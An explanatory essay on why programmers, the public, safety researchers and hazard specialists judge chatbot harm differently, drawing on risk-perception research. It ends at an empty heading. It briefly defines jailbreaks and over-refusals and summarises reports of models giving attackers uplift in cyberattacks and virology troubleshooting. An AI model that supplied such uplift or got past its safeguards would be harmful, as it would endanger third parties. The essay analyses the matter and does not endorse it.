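# Why lay and expert judgments of chatbot harm diverge

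## Who is judging, and which harms they have in mind

A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that lets people converse with a large language model (LLM), a computer system that developers train on enormous amounts of text to generate text. Developers also train their chatbots to refuse some requests. Refusing a harmless request is called an over-refusal. Users have found many ways around refusals, such as rewording a request or claiming to be a researcher. Any method that gets a chatbot to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse is called a jailbreak.

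Chatbots refuse some requests partly to prevent misuse, the deliberate use of a chatbot to harm other people. AI safety researchers consider misuse a serious risk. Some of them have in mind catastrophic misuse, such as creating a pathogen or launching a cyberattack that could kill or injure very many people or disable critical systems. Many people who use chatbots every day, including some very skilled programmers, find this worry silly or suspect it is a pretext for censorship.

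Specialists and the public disagreed about danger long before chatbots. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses) and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. Ann Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, compares that ranking with opinion polls from about the same time, in which the public worried most about chemical waste and water pollution and much less about indoor air pollution. Both groups were judging roughly the same problems, but with chatbots it is often unclear who is judging and which harms they have in mind.

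### Five groups

Research on risk perception usually divides people into laypeople and experts. That division is too coarse for judgments of chatbot harm, because two kinds of expertise are relevant: knowledge of the AI system and knowledge of the field in which someone would be harmed.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What members tend to know at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Adults sampled without regard to technical skill | Everyday use, if any, and the news |
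| Technical users | Programmers and other skilled users of AI who specialise neither in AI safety nor in the hazard concerned | What chatbots get right and wrong at work, and when they refuse |
| AI researchers | People who publish or work on AI, most of whom do not study safety | How to build and train models |
| Safety researchers | People whose work is to find and reduce the harms of AI systems | Jailbreaks, safeguards and tests of dangerous abilities |
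| Hazard specialists | Experts in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology, biosecurity or computer security | What an attacker would need, and where attackers tend to fail |

A programmer who works with a chatbot all day is an expert on the tool but very probably a layperson in virology. The programmer can say that the model invents functions that do not exist or refuses innocent questions, but is no better qualified than any other layperson to judge whether a paragraph of laboratory advice would rescue a failed experiment. A virologist who has never tried a jailbreak can judge the advice but may not know how easily a user could get the model to give it. Some people belong to two groups. A computer-security engineer is a hazard specialist when the subject is a cyberattack and a technical user when it is a pathogen.

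Even AI professionals have uneven knowledge of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts from universities, industry and safety research. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, which is one of the most basic concepts in safety research. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning ideas, but there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme. The questions also concerned very advanced AI in general rather than misuse. The survey is too small to measure the gap between the groups, but it is a good reason to check which experts were asked when a report cites the views of "AI experts".

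### Four kinds of harm

"Harm" is at least as broad a term as "expert". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early classification, divided the harms of language models into six areas, including toxic language, misinformation and malicious use. *HarmProfile* (2026) has 15 categories, including weapons and mass harm, hate, self-harm and intellectual property. Even "misuse" is broad. *LLM Harms* (2025) uses it to cover hate speech, academic cheating, fraud and attacks on computer systems, so a reader who learns that misuse is widespread might picture a student cheating on an essay or a thief emptying a bank account.

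Four kinds of harm account for most of the confusion between lay and expert judgments. One is offensive output, such as slurs, crude jokes, and text that demeans people. The harm comes from reading it, and any reader can judge it.

Another case is dangerous information that is easy to find elsewhere. The usual example is a recipe for a common illegal drug. Someone could hurt people with this information, but if the chatbot refuses to provide it, they can use a search engine or go to a library.

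Practical help towards catastrophe is a different harm, and it depends more on know-how than on facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, accepts that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already on the internet. It says that chatbots add speed, advice fitted to the user's situation, and some of the tacit knowledge that people normally pick up only by working in a laboratory. It also cites experts who counter that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and then carry out difficult procedures.

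The last kind of harm is harm to the user, which requires no attacker. In September 2025, according to UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted*, parents testified to the US Congress that chatbots had led or allowed their children to take their own lives. California then passed a law, SB 243, requiring chatbot companies to monitor conversations for suicidal thoughts. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of test requests for checking a model's safeguards, separates self-harm and emotional dependence from malicious use. The distinction is useful because a person can think chatbots are dangerous to lonely teenagers but useless to terrorists, or the reverse.

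People discussing chatbot harm can easily have different kinds of requests in mind without realizing it. One user asks for a crude joke about an ethnic group. Another asks how to make a common illegal drug. A third has been trying to grow a dangerous virus, describes what went wrong, and asks what to change. A chatbot may refuse all three in nearly the same polite words.

Suppose a programmer has seen a chatbot refuse to provide a joke and a recipe that are both easy to find online, and concludes that "chatbot harm" is about manners. A biosecurity specialist hears the same phrase and thinks of a request for help making a dangerous virus. Asked whether chatbot harm is a serious problem, the programmer will say no and the specialist will say yes, but both are right about the request they have in mind. They disagree only if they give different answers about the virus, and nobody has asked the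 programmer about that. Some of the divergence between lay and expert opinion may therefore disappear once everyone is judging the same request. A survey with questions only about "harm" or "misuse" can't show how much would remain.

### Hazard, risk and uplift

People also use "risk" in two senses, sometimes for the bad thing itself and sometimes for how much it ought to worry anyone. Bengio and colleagues separate these. A hazard is any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm. Risk is the "combination of the probability and severity of a harm". The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

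risk = probability × consequence

Take an invented case, an attack that would kill 100,000 people. If the chance of it in any year is 1%, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected toll is 10. The hazard is identical in both cases and the risk differs a hundredfold. Someone who says "this never happens" is talking about the probability, and someone who says "this would be a massacre" is talking about the consequence; neither has yet said anything about the risk. (Multiplication is not the only possible rule. One might give extra weight to disasters from which a society could not recover.)

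For decisions about chatbots, the total risk matters less than the part the chatbot adds. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a chatbot than with the other tools available, such as a search engine. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines uplift slightly differently, as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. A chatbot looks far more dangerous compared with no help at all than compared with an internet connection, and researchers who have run uplift trials mostly use the internet as the baseline.

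In the invented case, the risk a chatbot adds is the increase in the chance of the attack multiplied by the 100,000 deaths. If chatbots raised the yearly chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, they would add 10 expected deaths a year, which can be described as a doubling of the danger or as a negligible change. The drug recipe scores close to zero on this measure, however shocking it looks, while a dull answer about laboratory technique could score much higher.

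### What chatbots could do by late 2026

Opinions about chatbots go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues write that when ChatGPT launched in late 2022, general-purpose AI systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts, or match experts on PhD-level science questions. Three years later, the leading systems could do all three.

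The abilities that matter for misuse improved just as fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that models could manage apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023, meaning those suited to someone with under a year's experience. By 2025, some were completing tasks that typically require ten years or more. In 2024, the institute first tested a model that beat PhD holders on its biology question set. It notes that knowledge alone falls far short of the support a trained researcher gives in the laboratory, so it also tests troubleshooting and the writing of experimental protocols. By the end of 2025, models had surpassed PhD-level experts on those tasks too. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

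By September 2026 Anthropic was describing lone operators who had used its models to sustain hacking campaigns against many victims at once, work that a year earlier would have taken several skilled people. It also said its tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. This is not a finding that the current models are dangerous, and Anthropic has an interest in seeming both powerful and careful. Still, the change makes it important to know when someone formed their opinion. A technical user who decided in 2023, or even in mid-2025, that a chatbot could do little for a malicious biologist may well have been right then, but may not have checked since.

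### Why there is no answer key

If one of the five groups were known to be right, the others' errors would be easy to measure. Some hazards allow an independent check. Anyone who doubts an estimate of road deaths, for example, can count the crashes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) contrasted such hazards with new ones, which then included nuclear power and recombinant DNA. For the new hazards, analysts had to rely on theory, often using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. Deciding which branches belong in the tree takes judgment, however technical the result looks.

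Catastrophic misuse of chatbots is one of the new hazards. There is no known case of someone using a chatbot to kill people on a mass scale in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Four years without such an attack would be 96% likely if the chance were 1% every year, and 99.96% likely if it were 0.01%. The record therefore barely helps distinguish the two figures, which in the invented case above were the difference between 1,000 expected deaths a year and 10. This calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year. Models were weaker for most of that period, so the record is even less informative about current ones.

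The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risk taxonomies, includes one that labels some harms of language models, such as hate speech and false information, "observed" and others only "anticipated". Bengio and colleagues similarly report that there is now robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media, while evidence on some future dangers comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Researchers cannot directly test whether AI helps people make biological weapons, because helping volunteers towards a real weapon, or publishing the results, could break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons. They instead test harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue about how far the results apply to real weapons.

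Real-world cases also need interpretation. Anthropic describes five sets of users whose biological research could have supported weapons development, but says it is not claiming that any of them intended harm. The same work could have led to vaccines. The company also concedes that a test of what a model can do cannot show that anyone would use that ability to build a weapon.

Slovic and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about deferring to experts, who may be as overconfident as anyone else when they have to go beyond their data. They showed professional car mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with whole branches missing. The mechanics were almost as slow as laypeople to notice how much was missing. Slovic and colleagues also describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height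 at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true figure, and all seven ranges missed. With sound ranges and independent errors, that would happen less than 1% of the time, though engineers judging the same embankment were probably making some of the same mistakes.

A virologist's judgment about virology is still better than a layperson's, but each group sees a different part of the problem, and its view has limits. Technical users see their own requests and refusals but not those of strangers. Many safety researchers presumably entered the field because they were already worried. Hazard specialists know how attacks fail, but may have last tried a chatbot two generations ago. Agreement between groups doesn't prove them right. Surveys find that the public supports limits on chatbots, as many safety researchers do,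 but the two groups could have entirely different harms in mind.

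## What research on risk perception predicts

The psychology of risk perception grew out of the policy question of how safe is safe enough. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to answer it from economic data, assuming that society had already reached a roughly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. Doubts about Starr's assumptions led Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein to ask people directly instead, as they recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Their approach, the psychometric paradigm, uses people's ratings of a hazard's qualities, such as dread and unfamiliarity, to explain how risky they think it is.

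### Nine ratings and two factors

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. Some ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Others judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales.

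Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the exercise with 75 American adults from an online labour market. These are their average ratings for three of the items:

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Delay | immediate harm | delayed harm | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
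| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Age | new | old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Dread | people can think about it calmly | people feel gut-level dread | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
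| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, and people thought scientists understood them about equally well. Their ratings differed most on catastrophe, dread and severity, and nuclear power scored 64 for overall risk, compared with 20 for X-rays. Motor vehicles, which kill many more people than nuclear power does, scored 50.

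Many of the nine ratings rise and fall together. For example, people usually consider a hazard uncontrollable if they consider it involuntary. Factor analysis uses such correlations to find a few weighted combinations of the ratings that can summarize all nine, and here two were enough. They accounted for 59% and 21% of the variation in the ratings in 1978, and for 47% and 37% in the replication.

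Psychologists call the two factors dread risk and unknown risk, as in Slovic's 1987 *Science* article *Perception of risk*. Dread risk combines lack of control, catastrophic and fatal consequences, gut-level fear, and an unequal split of risks and benefits. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. The factors were less distinct in the original data, where ratings of gut-level dread correlated about equally with both. "Dread risk" is best understood as a label for a group of characteristics that includes fear.

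Dread predicts lay opinion better than unknown risk does. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. The evidence on unknown risk is less clear. In the replication, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that better-understood hazards were rated as riskier once they controlled for dread. Nuclear power was an outlier on unknown risk in 1978. By 2013 it ranked tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, but it was still second in perceived risk, behind handguns. If chatbots follow the same course, years of daily use could make them familiar without making the public less worried about catastrophic misuse.

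Where a chatbot falls on these scales depends on the harm someone has in mind. A crude joke would score low on nearly everything that makes up dread. A pathogen that someone made with a chatbot's help could kill many people at once, and the victims would have had no choice or control. (German researchers have applied a version of the method to AI.)

### What the experts were counting

The best-known comparison of experts and laypeople is in *Rating the Risks* (1979). Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked League members, students, members of a service club, and a group of experts to judge how risky the 30 items were. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The experts rated it much less risky than the lay groups did, but rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier.

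The psychologists then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the items. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups. Squaring these correlations shows that the death estimates account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings and 25% to 38% in the lay groups' ratings. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year.

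When researchers asked laypeople how many people die from each cause in a year, their answers were fairly similar to the technical estimates. But they used "risk" to mean more than annual deaths. The League members' and students' own death estimates for normal and disastrous years, combined with their ratings of dread and severity, predicted their risk judgments almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. The experts' judgments were unrelated to any of the nine scales.

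Nuclear power shows why it matters how many deaths people expect in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. Official reviewers later said they were certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow, so the expert figure wasn't a secure benchmark either.

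Someone who equated risk with recorded deaths would rate the risk of catastrophic chatbot misuse at zero, and a programmer who points to the absence of victims is reasoning in roughly this way. Safety researchers, like the laypeople in the 1979 study, give more weight to a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Chatbots' short record is weak evidence of safety, but estimates of the worst case can also be wildly wrong.

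This old comparison may offer little support for general claims about experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and the later ones often failed to separate expertise from social and demographic differences. For example, if the experts in a sample were mostly well-paid men, and such men worried less about most hazards, the study would find a gap that had nothing to do with expertise. A survey that compares AI researchers with the public has the same problem.

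Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) report in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* that only one earlier study had tested the accuracy of expert and lay risk judgments, with a mixed group of 15 experts. They compared how insurance underwriters and university students judged the likelihood of various life-threatening events, and report that both groups ranked the events quite well.

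Rowe and Wright's review found poor evidence for a general difference between expert and lay judgments, but it doesn't show that the two groups agree. Large differences do turn up in particular fields. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found large differences between toxicologists and laypeople, and also among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. Experts could disagree in the same way about whether tests of chatbots on harmless stand-ins for weapons work predict what the chatbots could do in the real work, however well those experts know their field.

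### Differences between hazards and between people

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argues that novelty contributes little to perceived risk, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in people's judgments unexplained. An earlier critique, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, puts the explained share at only about 20% and attributes higher figures to a "statistical illusion" caused by averaging.

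An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is the sum of a shared part, which the two factors predict perfectly, and a personal part that varies independently and has four times the variance. For individual ratings, the factors explain

1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

of the variation. Now average the ratings of 76 people before doing the analysis. The personal parts mostly cancel out, and the factors explain

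1 / (1 + 4/76) ≈ 95%.

Both figures are correct. The factors predict a group's average judgment very well but any one member's judgment poorly.

Defenders of the paradigm accept part of this. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) agrees that averaging inflates the relationships, but points out that most studies without averaging also changed the question. They examined why one person sees more risk than another instead of why one hazard seems riskier than another. Either change could have caused the drop in explanatory power. When 30 laypeople each rated 34 hazards and researchers analysed each person separately, the factors lost explanatory power, but much less than critics had often reported. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) finds that catastrophic potential and exposure may also help explain why people differ from one another.

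The best-supported results in research on risk perception explain why people fear some hazards more than others, such as nuclear power more than X-rays. The research has a more disputed record in explaining why people judge the same hazard differently, as when a programmer and a safety researcher disagree about chatbot misuse. It therefore gives good reason to expect most people to rate a chatbot-assisted pandemic as worse than a chatbot's rude joke, but much less reason to expect any particular gap between programmers and safety researchers. Any explanation of that gap has to draw on other mechanisms as well.

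### Memory and resemblance

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to estimate how often various causes of death occur. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.

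Newspapers showed much the same bias. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues describe an analysis of two American newspapers that ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Coverage and people's estimates of death rates remained closely correlated after the researchers controlled for the true rates. Newspapers may shape fears, or editors may print what readers already care about.

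Availability can also make people too calm. Slovic and colleagues cite research on residents of flood plains, who tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to prepare for. Similarly, nearly every trip seemed to confirm to drivers that they were safe. On the figures of the time, a fatal accident happened about once in every 3.5 million trips, but the risk of death over a lifetime of 40,000 trips was about 1%.

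A technical user's experience is like the driver's, only less informative. If a form of misuse occurs once in a billion conversations, someone who sees a random sample of 10,000 has a 99.999% chance of never encountering it. A programmer's own 10,000 conversations are even less likely to include it, because the programmer isn't trying to hurt anyone. The programmer sees ordinary work and an occasional refusal that looks silly, so availability predicts that programmers will be calm about misuse and irritated by safeguards. Most members of the public have fewer conversations to remember, so news stories should influence them more, and they will worry about whatever harms the news covers most.

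Safety researchers work with a different sample again, made up of jailbreaks and failed safeguards. They also imagine attacks in detail, and both should make attacks seem more likely to them. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing a remote danger can make it seem riskier, even if the discussion is meant to reassure. In their example, an engineer explains why each possible leak from a nuclear waste store is improbable, and leaves the audience thinking about how many things could go wrong. Safety researchers could be overestimating a danger because of the examples they have in mind, which is also why programmers underestimate it.

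People may also react to a new risk according to what it reminds them of, a suggestion that Slovic and colleagues' *Psychometric Study* attributes to the psychologists Johnson and Tversky. After someone poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol, people became afraid of other over-the-counter drugs but apparently not of foods, which were just as easy to tamper with. A chatbot resembles a search engine in some ways and a knowledgeable accomplice in others. A programmer who sees it as a better search engine has little reason to fear it, while a biosecurity specialist who has watched experienced colleagues rescue failed experiments may see it as an accomplice.

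### Benefit and control

Psychologists often report an inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. People who think a technology is very useful tend to think it is safe, while those who dislike it tend to call it useless and dangerous. The usual explanation is that people judge both risk and benefit from their general feeling about the technology. This would make technical users less worried about chatbots, since many of them rely on chatbots for work, while members of the public who get little from chatbots would see more danger in them.

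The link isn't universal. Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relationship between risk and benefit across their 30 items, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found essentially none. The link might still hold between people who disagree about one technology, even if it fails across a list of different ones. A study by Tiemann and Tiemann, which Slovic and colleagues summarise, looked at individuals and found several patterns. "Polarized" people saw high-benefit activities as low-risk, while others saw some activities as both highly beneficial and highly risky. An early comparison of people for and against nuclear power found that they differed significantly in their beliefs about its benefits but not about its risks.

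A technical user's enthusiasm could reduce perceived risk, or it could make the same risk seem worth taking. A safety researcher can be just as enthusiastic about the benefits and still think the risk is high. Researchers have to ask about risk and benefit separately in surveys to tell these attitudes apart.

Studies of risk ratings give little support to the idea that technical users are calm about chatbots because they feel in control. These users do choose to use a chatbot, decide what to ask and can ignore the answer, and Starr's figures suggested that people tolerate far more risk when exposure is voluntary. But in the 1978 ratings, neither voluntariness nor control correlated noticeably with perceived risk. In the replication, hazards rated more controllable scored as *more* risky when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other ratings constant, though that result is fragile because it comes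 from fitting nine closely related ratings to only 30 items.

Control may do more to make a risk acceptable than to make it look small. In the nuclear comparison, people who thought the public was exposed involuntarily also tended to call the risks unacceptable. Victims of misuse are exposed involuntarily, whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. Programmers control their own conversations with a model, but not what a stranger does with it. If technical users feel safe because they are in control, they may be thinking of errors or harm to themselves when they answer. A question explicitly about a stranger's attack concerns a risk they control no more than the public does. Safety researchers might have a little more control, but much of their work is finding out how safeguards fail.

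### Trust and group loyalty

Most people cannot check claims about biological weapons themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. *Public perception of risk* describes trust as a judgment of other people's competence, values and honesty, and notes that people consider whether an expert has a vested interest.

In the nuclear disputes, the industry told the public that its technology was safe, so people who distrusted the industry had more reason to worry. AI companies often warn that their own products could be dangerous. Someone who distrusts them might doubt their safeguards and worry more, or doubt their warnings and worry less. Distrust could therefore make members of the public more alarmed if they mostly hear promises of safety, and make technical users more dismissive if they mostly hear why a chatbot refused a request. Safety researchers can often examine the tests themselves,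 so the honesty of a company's announcements should matter less to them.

Sjöberg thinks this kind of social trust has only a marginal influence and that trust in the science matters more. A programmer might consider a company's researchers sincere and still doubt that an experiment with harmless bacteria reveals anything about weapons. Better evidence might change that programmer's mind, but a more likeable spokesperson wouldn't.

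Group loyalty is another possible influence. In 1982 Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky criticised psychometric research for ignoring the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues later developed the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to adopt the beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. An individual usually suffers no harm from being wrong about a distant danger but can suffer for disagreeing with friends. Technical skill doesn't necessarily weaken this tendency to side with the group. In a 2012 study of American adults, Kahan's group found that disagreement over climate change between people with different values was greatest among the most scientifically literate and numerate.

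The theory predicts that programmers will worry little about chatbots if their peers value free access to information on principle and see talk of misuse as an argument for censorship. It predicts that safety researchers will be concerned, because their colleagues might find indifference to misuse strange. The general public should show no consistent pattern unless political parties or other large groups take sides.

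Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, questioned how much the older Cultural Theory explains, and he later estimated that it accounts for no more than 5% to 10% of the variation in perceived risk. But broad worldviews may be too blunt a measure. A questionnaire about hierarchy and individualism could easily miss the more specific norms of a programmers' forum, which probably matter more to its members.

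### When the specialists are the alarmed ones

Most of this research tries to explain why the public fears something that specialists consider safe. Christiansen and Hallsson's *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* starts from cases in which much of the public wants to restrict a technology that scientific experts believe is harmless. With chatbots, safety specialists are among the most alarmed, so expertise doesn't always reduce worry. The reversal is only partial, because many members of the public are also worried and some AI researchers disagree with their colleagues in safety.

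Experts have worried more than the public before, as they did about radon in 1987. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms, warned the public about the remote chance of contamination by newly created organisms. Slovic and colleagues report that people first praised the researchers for acting responsibly. As the scenarios became more frightening and the publicity grew, people came to see the researchers as villains, and the researchers regretted raising the subject. Radon does cause lung cancer, whereas the dangers of recombinant DNA were hypothetical. Alarm among specialists is therefore a reason to look at their evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is real.

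Familiarity and daily benefit do not explain safety researchers' judgments well. These researchers use chatbots constantly, know them well, and often find them very useful. If familiarity and benefit were enough to make people calm, safety researchers would be among the calmest. Familiarity with ordinary use might still reassure a programmer, but that explanation depends on what people see when they use the model, which is the availability heuristic again. Availability explains the researchers' alarm fairly well because it predicts alarm in whoever sees the most attacks and does not assume that experts are calm.

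Sjöberg's account of experts is less successful. He found that experts perceive risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. This exception can be very narrow. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a study in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation gave low ratings to every hazard of nuclear technology but were as worried as the public about radon. This fits the idea that expertise in software gives a programmer no special insight into pathogens. But safety researchers at AI companies help manage the risks of chatbots, so Sjöberg's account predicts that they will be calm about those risks.

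Self-selection could explain the discrepancy. People who think nuclear power is dangerous seldom make a career of running it, while people who think AI is dangerous may choose a career in AI safety for that reason. Part of Sjöberg's result might therefore come from who takes which job, without responsibility for a hazard changing anyone's opinion. Researchers could check this by asking new recruits to safety teams and model-building teams for their estimates when they arrive and again after two years. If the safety recruits were already far more worried on their first day, the work could explain only what changed afterwards.

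Trust and cultural cognition are also consistent with the reversal, but they may fit it too easily, since distrust can account for either alarm or calm and a group can adopt almost any position. These theories are useful only if researchers derive predictions from them before collecting the data. Suppose researchers show programmers a representative sample of real attempts at misuse. If programmers are calm mainly because of availability, most of them should become more worried, whoever presents the sample. If they are calm mainly because of group loyalty, the sample should have much more effect when it comes from a respected open-source developer than when it comes from an AI company's safety team.

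## How retelling makes a risk seem larger or smaller

Very few people have watched anyone misuse a chatbot to cause serious harm. What they know comes from news stories, screenshots and colleagues, and everyone who passes a story on leaves something out. Most studies of risk ratings ask people to judge a list of hazards without recording what they have heard about them. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to address this omission in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They wanted to explain why the public is sometimes very worried about hazards that experts consider minor, and pays little attention to others that experts consider serious. They call it social amplification when a risk comes to seem larger as information about it spreads, and social attenuation when it comes to seem smaller.

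### From event to ripple

The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, the discovery of pollution, or a report of exposure to a chemical. The signals people draw from the event contain more than facts. In one of Kasperson and colleagues' examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency measures how much of a pollutant a source emits each day. Someone may then infer that the emission threatens health, judge that it exceeds the allowable level, and attach a symbol such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing symbols changes a message more than anything else.

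The signals then pass through "amplification stations", which include scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and circles of friends or colleagues. Despite the name, a station can also weaken a signal. Each station takes in only some of the information, interprets it using mental shortcuts and its own values, checks the interpretation with its peers, and sends out a new message. The perceived risk changes with how much information there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and images call to mind. Heavy coverage can increase concern even if it is accurate.

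Scientists can filter information about a risk before it reaches journalists and politicians. In 1984 the EPA was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was anxious about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not about the risk from the air.

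The public's response to an event depends partly on its signal value, which is what people infer from it about future dangers. A train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a recombinant-DNA laboratory may alarm a whole country if people conclude that nobody is in control. Even reassurance can be an ominous signal. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that when regulators call a contaminant in the water a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about those who will be harmed.

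Reacting to an event's signal value can be rational. A near miss can be good evidence that a safety system doesn't work, even though it injures nobody. But the inference from the event to future danger needs checking, and a retelling often includes the conclusion without the details needed to check it.

An event can have effects far beyond the harm it directly causes. Radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide, and more opposition to nuclear power. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%.

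Reactions to a risk can also increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of running one.

Some effects of media coverage last after the coverage fades. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research on genetically modified food, in which people saw more risk and less benefit as media attention grew. When the coverage died down, perceived risk seemed to fall, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year.

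### How a serious hazard gets played down

Kasperson and colleagues' examples of attenuation include smoking, driving without a seat belt, and indoor radon, which worried EPA experts more than it worried the public. They call attenuation indispensable because nobody could cope with worrying about every risk they encounter in a day. But it can also leave people unprotected from deadly risks.

American opioids are a more recent case. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study by Cantor and colleagues of the signals people received about these drugs. Before 2011 the warning signs were increasing, but the muted public response allowed the crisis to grow into a national health emergency. Media attention and a public search for someone to hold accountable later brought the response more in line with the problem. Cantor and colleagues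 found the framework useful for organising this history, but thought it paid too little attention to economic incentives, which is a serious omission when companies make money from the hazard.

People can underestimate a hazard even when the news covers it. *Reporting on the opioid crisis (2000–2018)* follows the coverage in *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper. Between 2001 and 2008, its stories were often lurid and concentrated on abuse, theft, and people who collected prescriptions from several doctors. Between 2008 and 2011, the newspaper began shifting towards treating opioids as a public health problem. The early stories probably amplified the threat from people who used opioids illegally, but a patient taking pills as prescribed could have read them all without feeling at risk.

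More news coverage of chatbots could likewise make catastrophic misuse seem less serious if most stories about "AI safety" concern rude jokes and refused recipes.

### Passing a warning down a line

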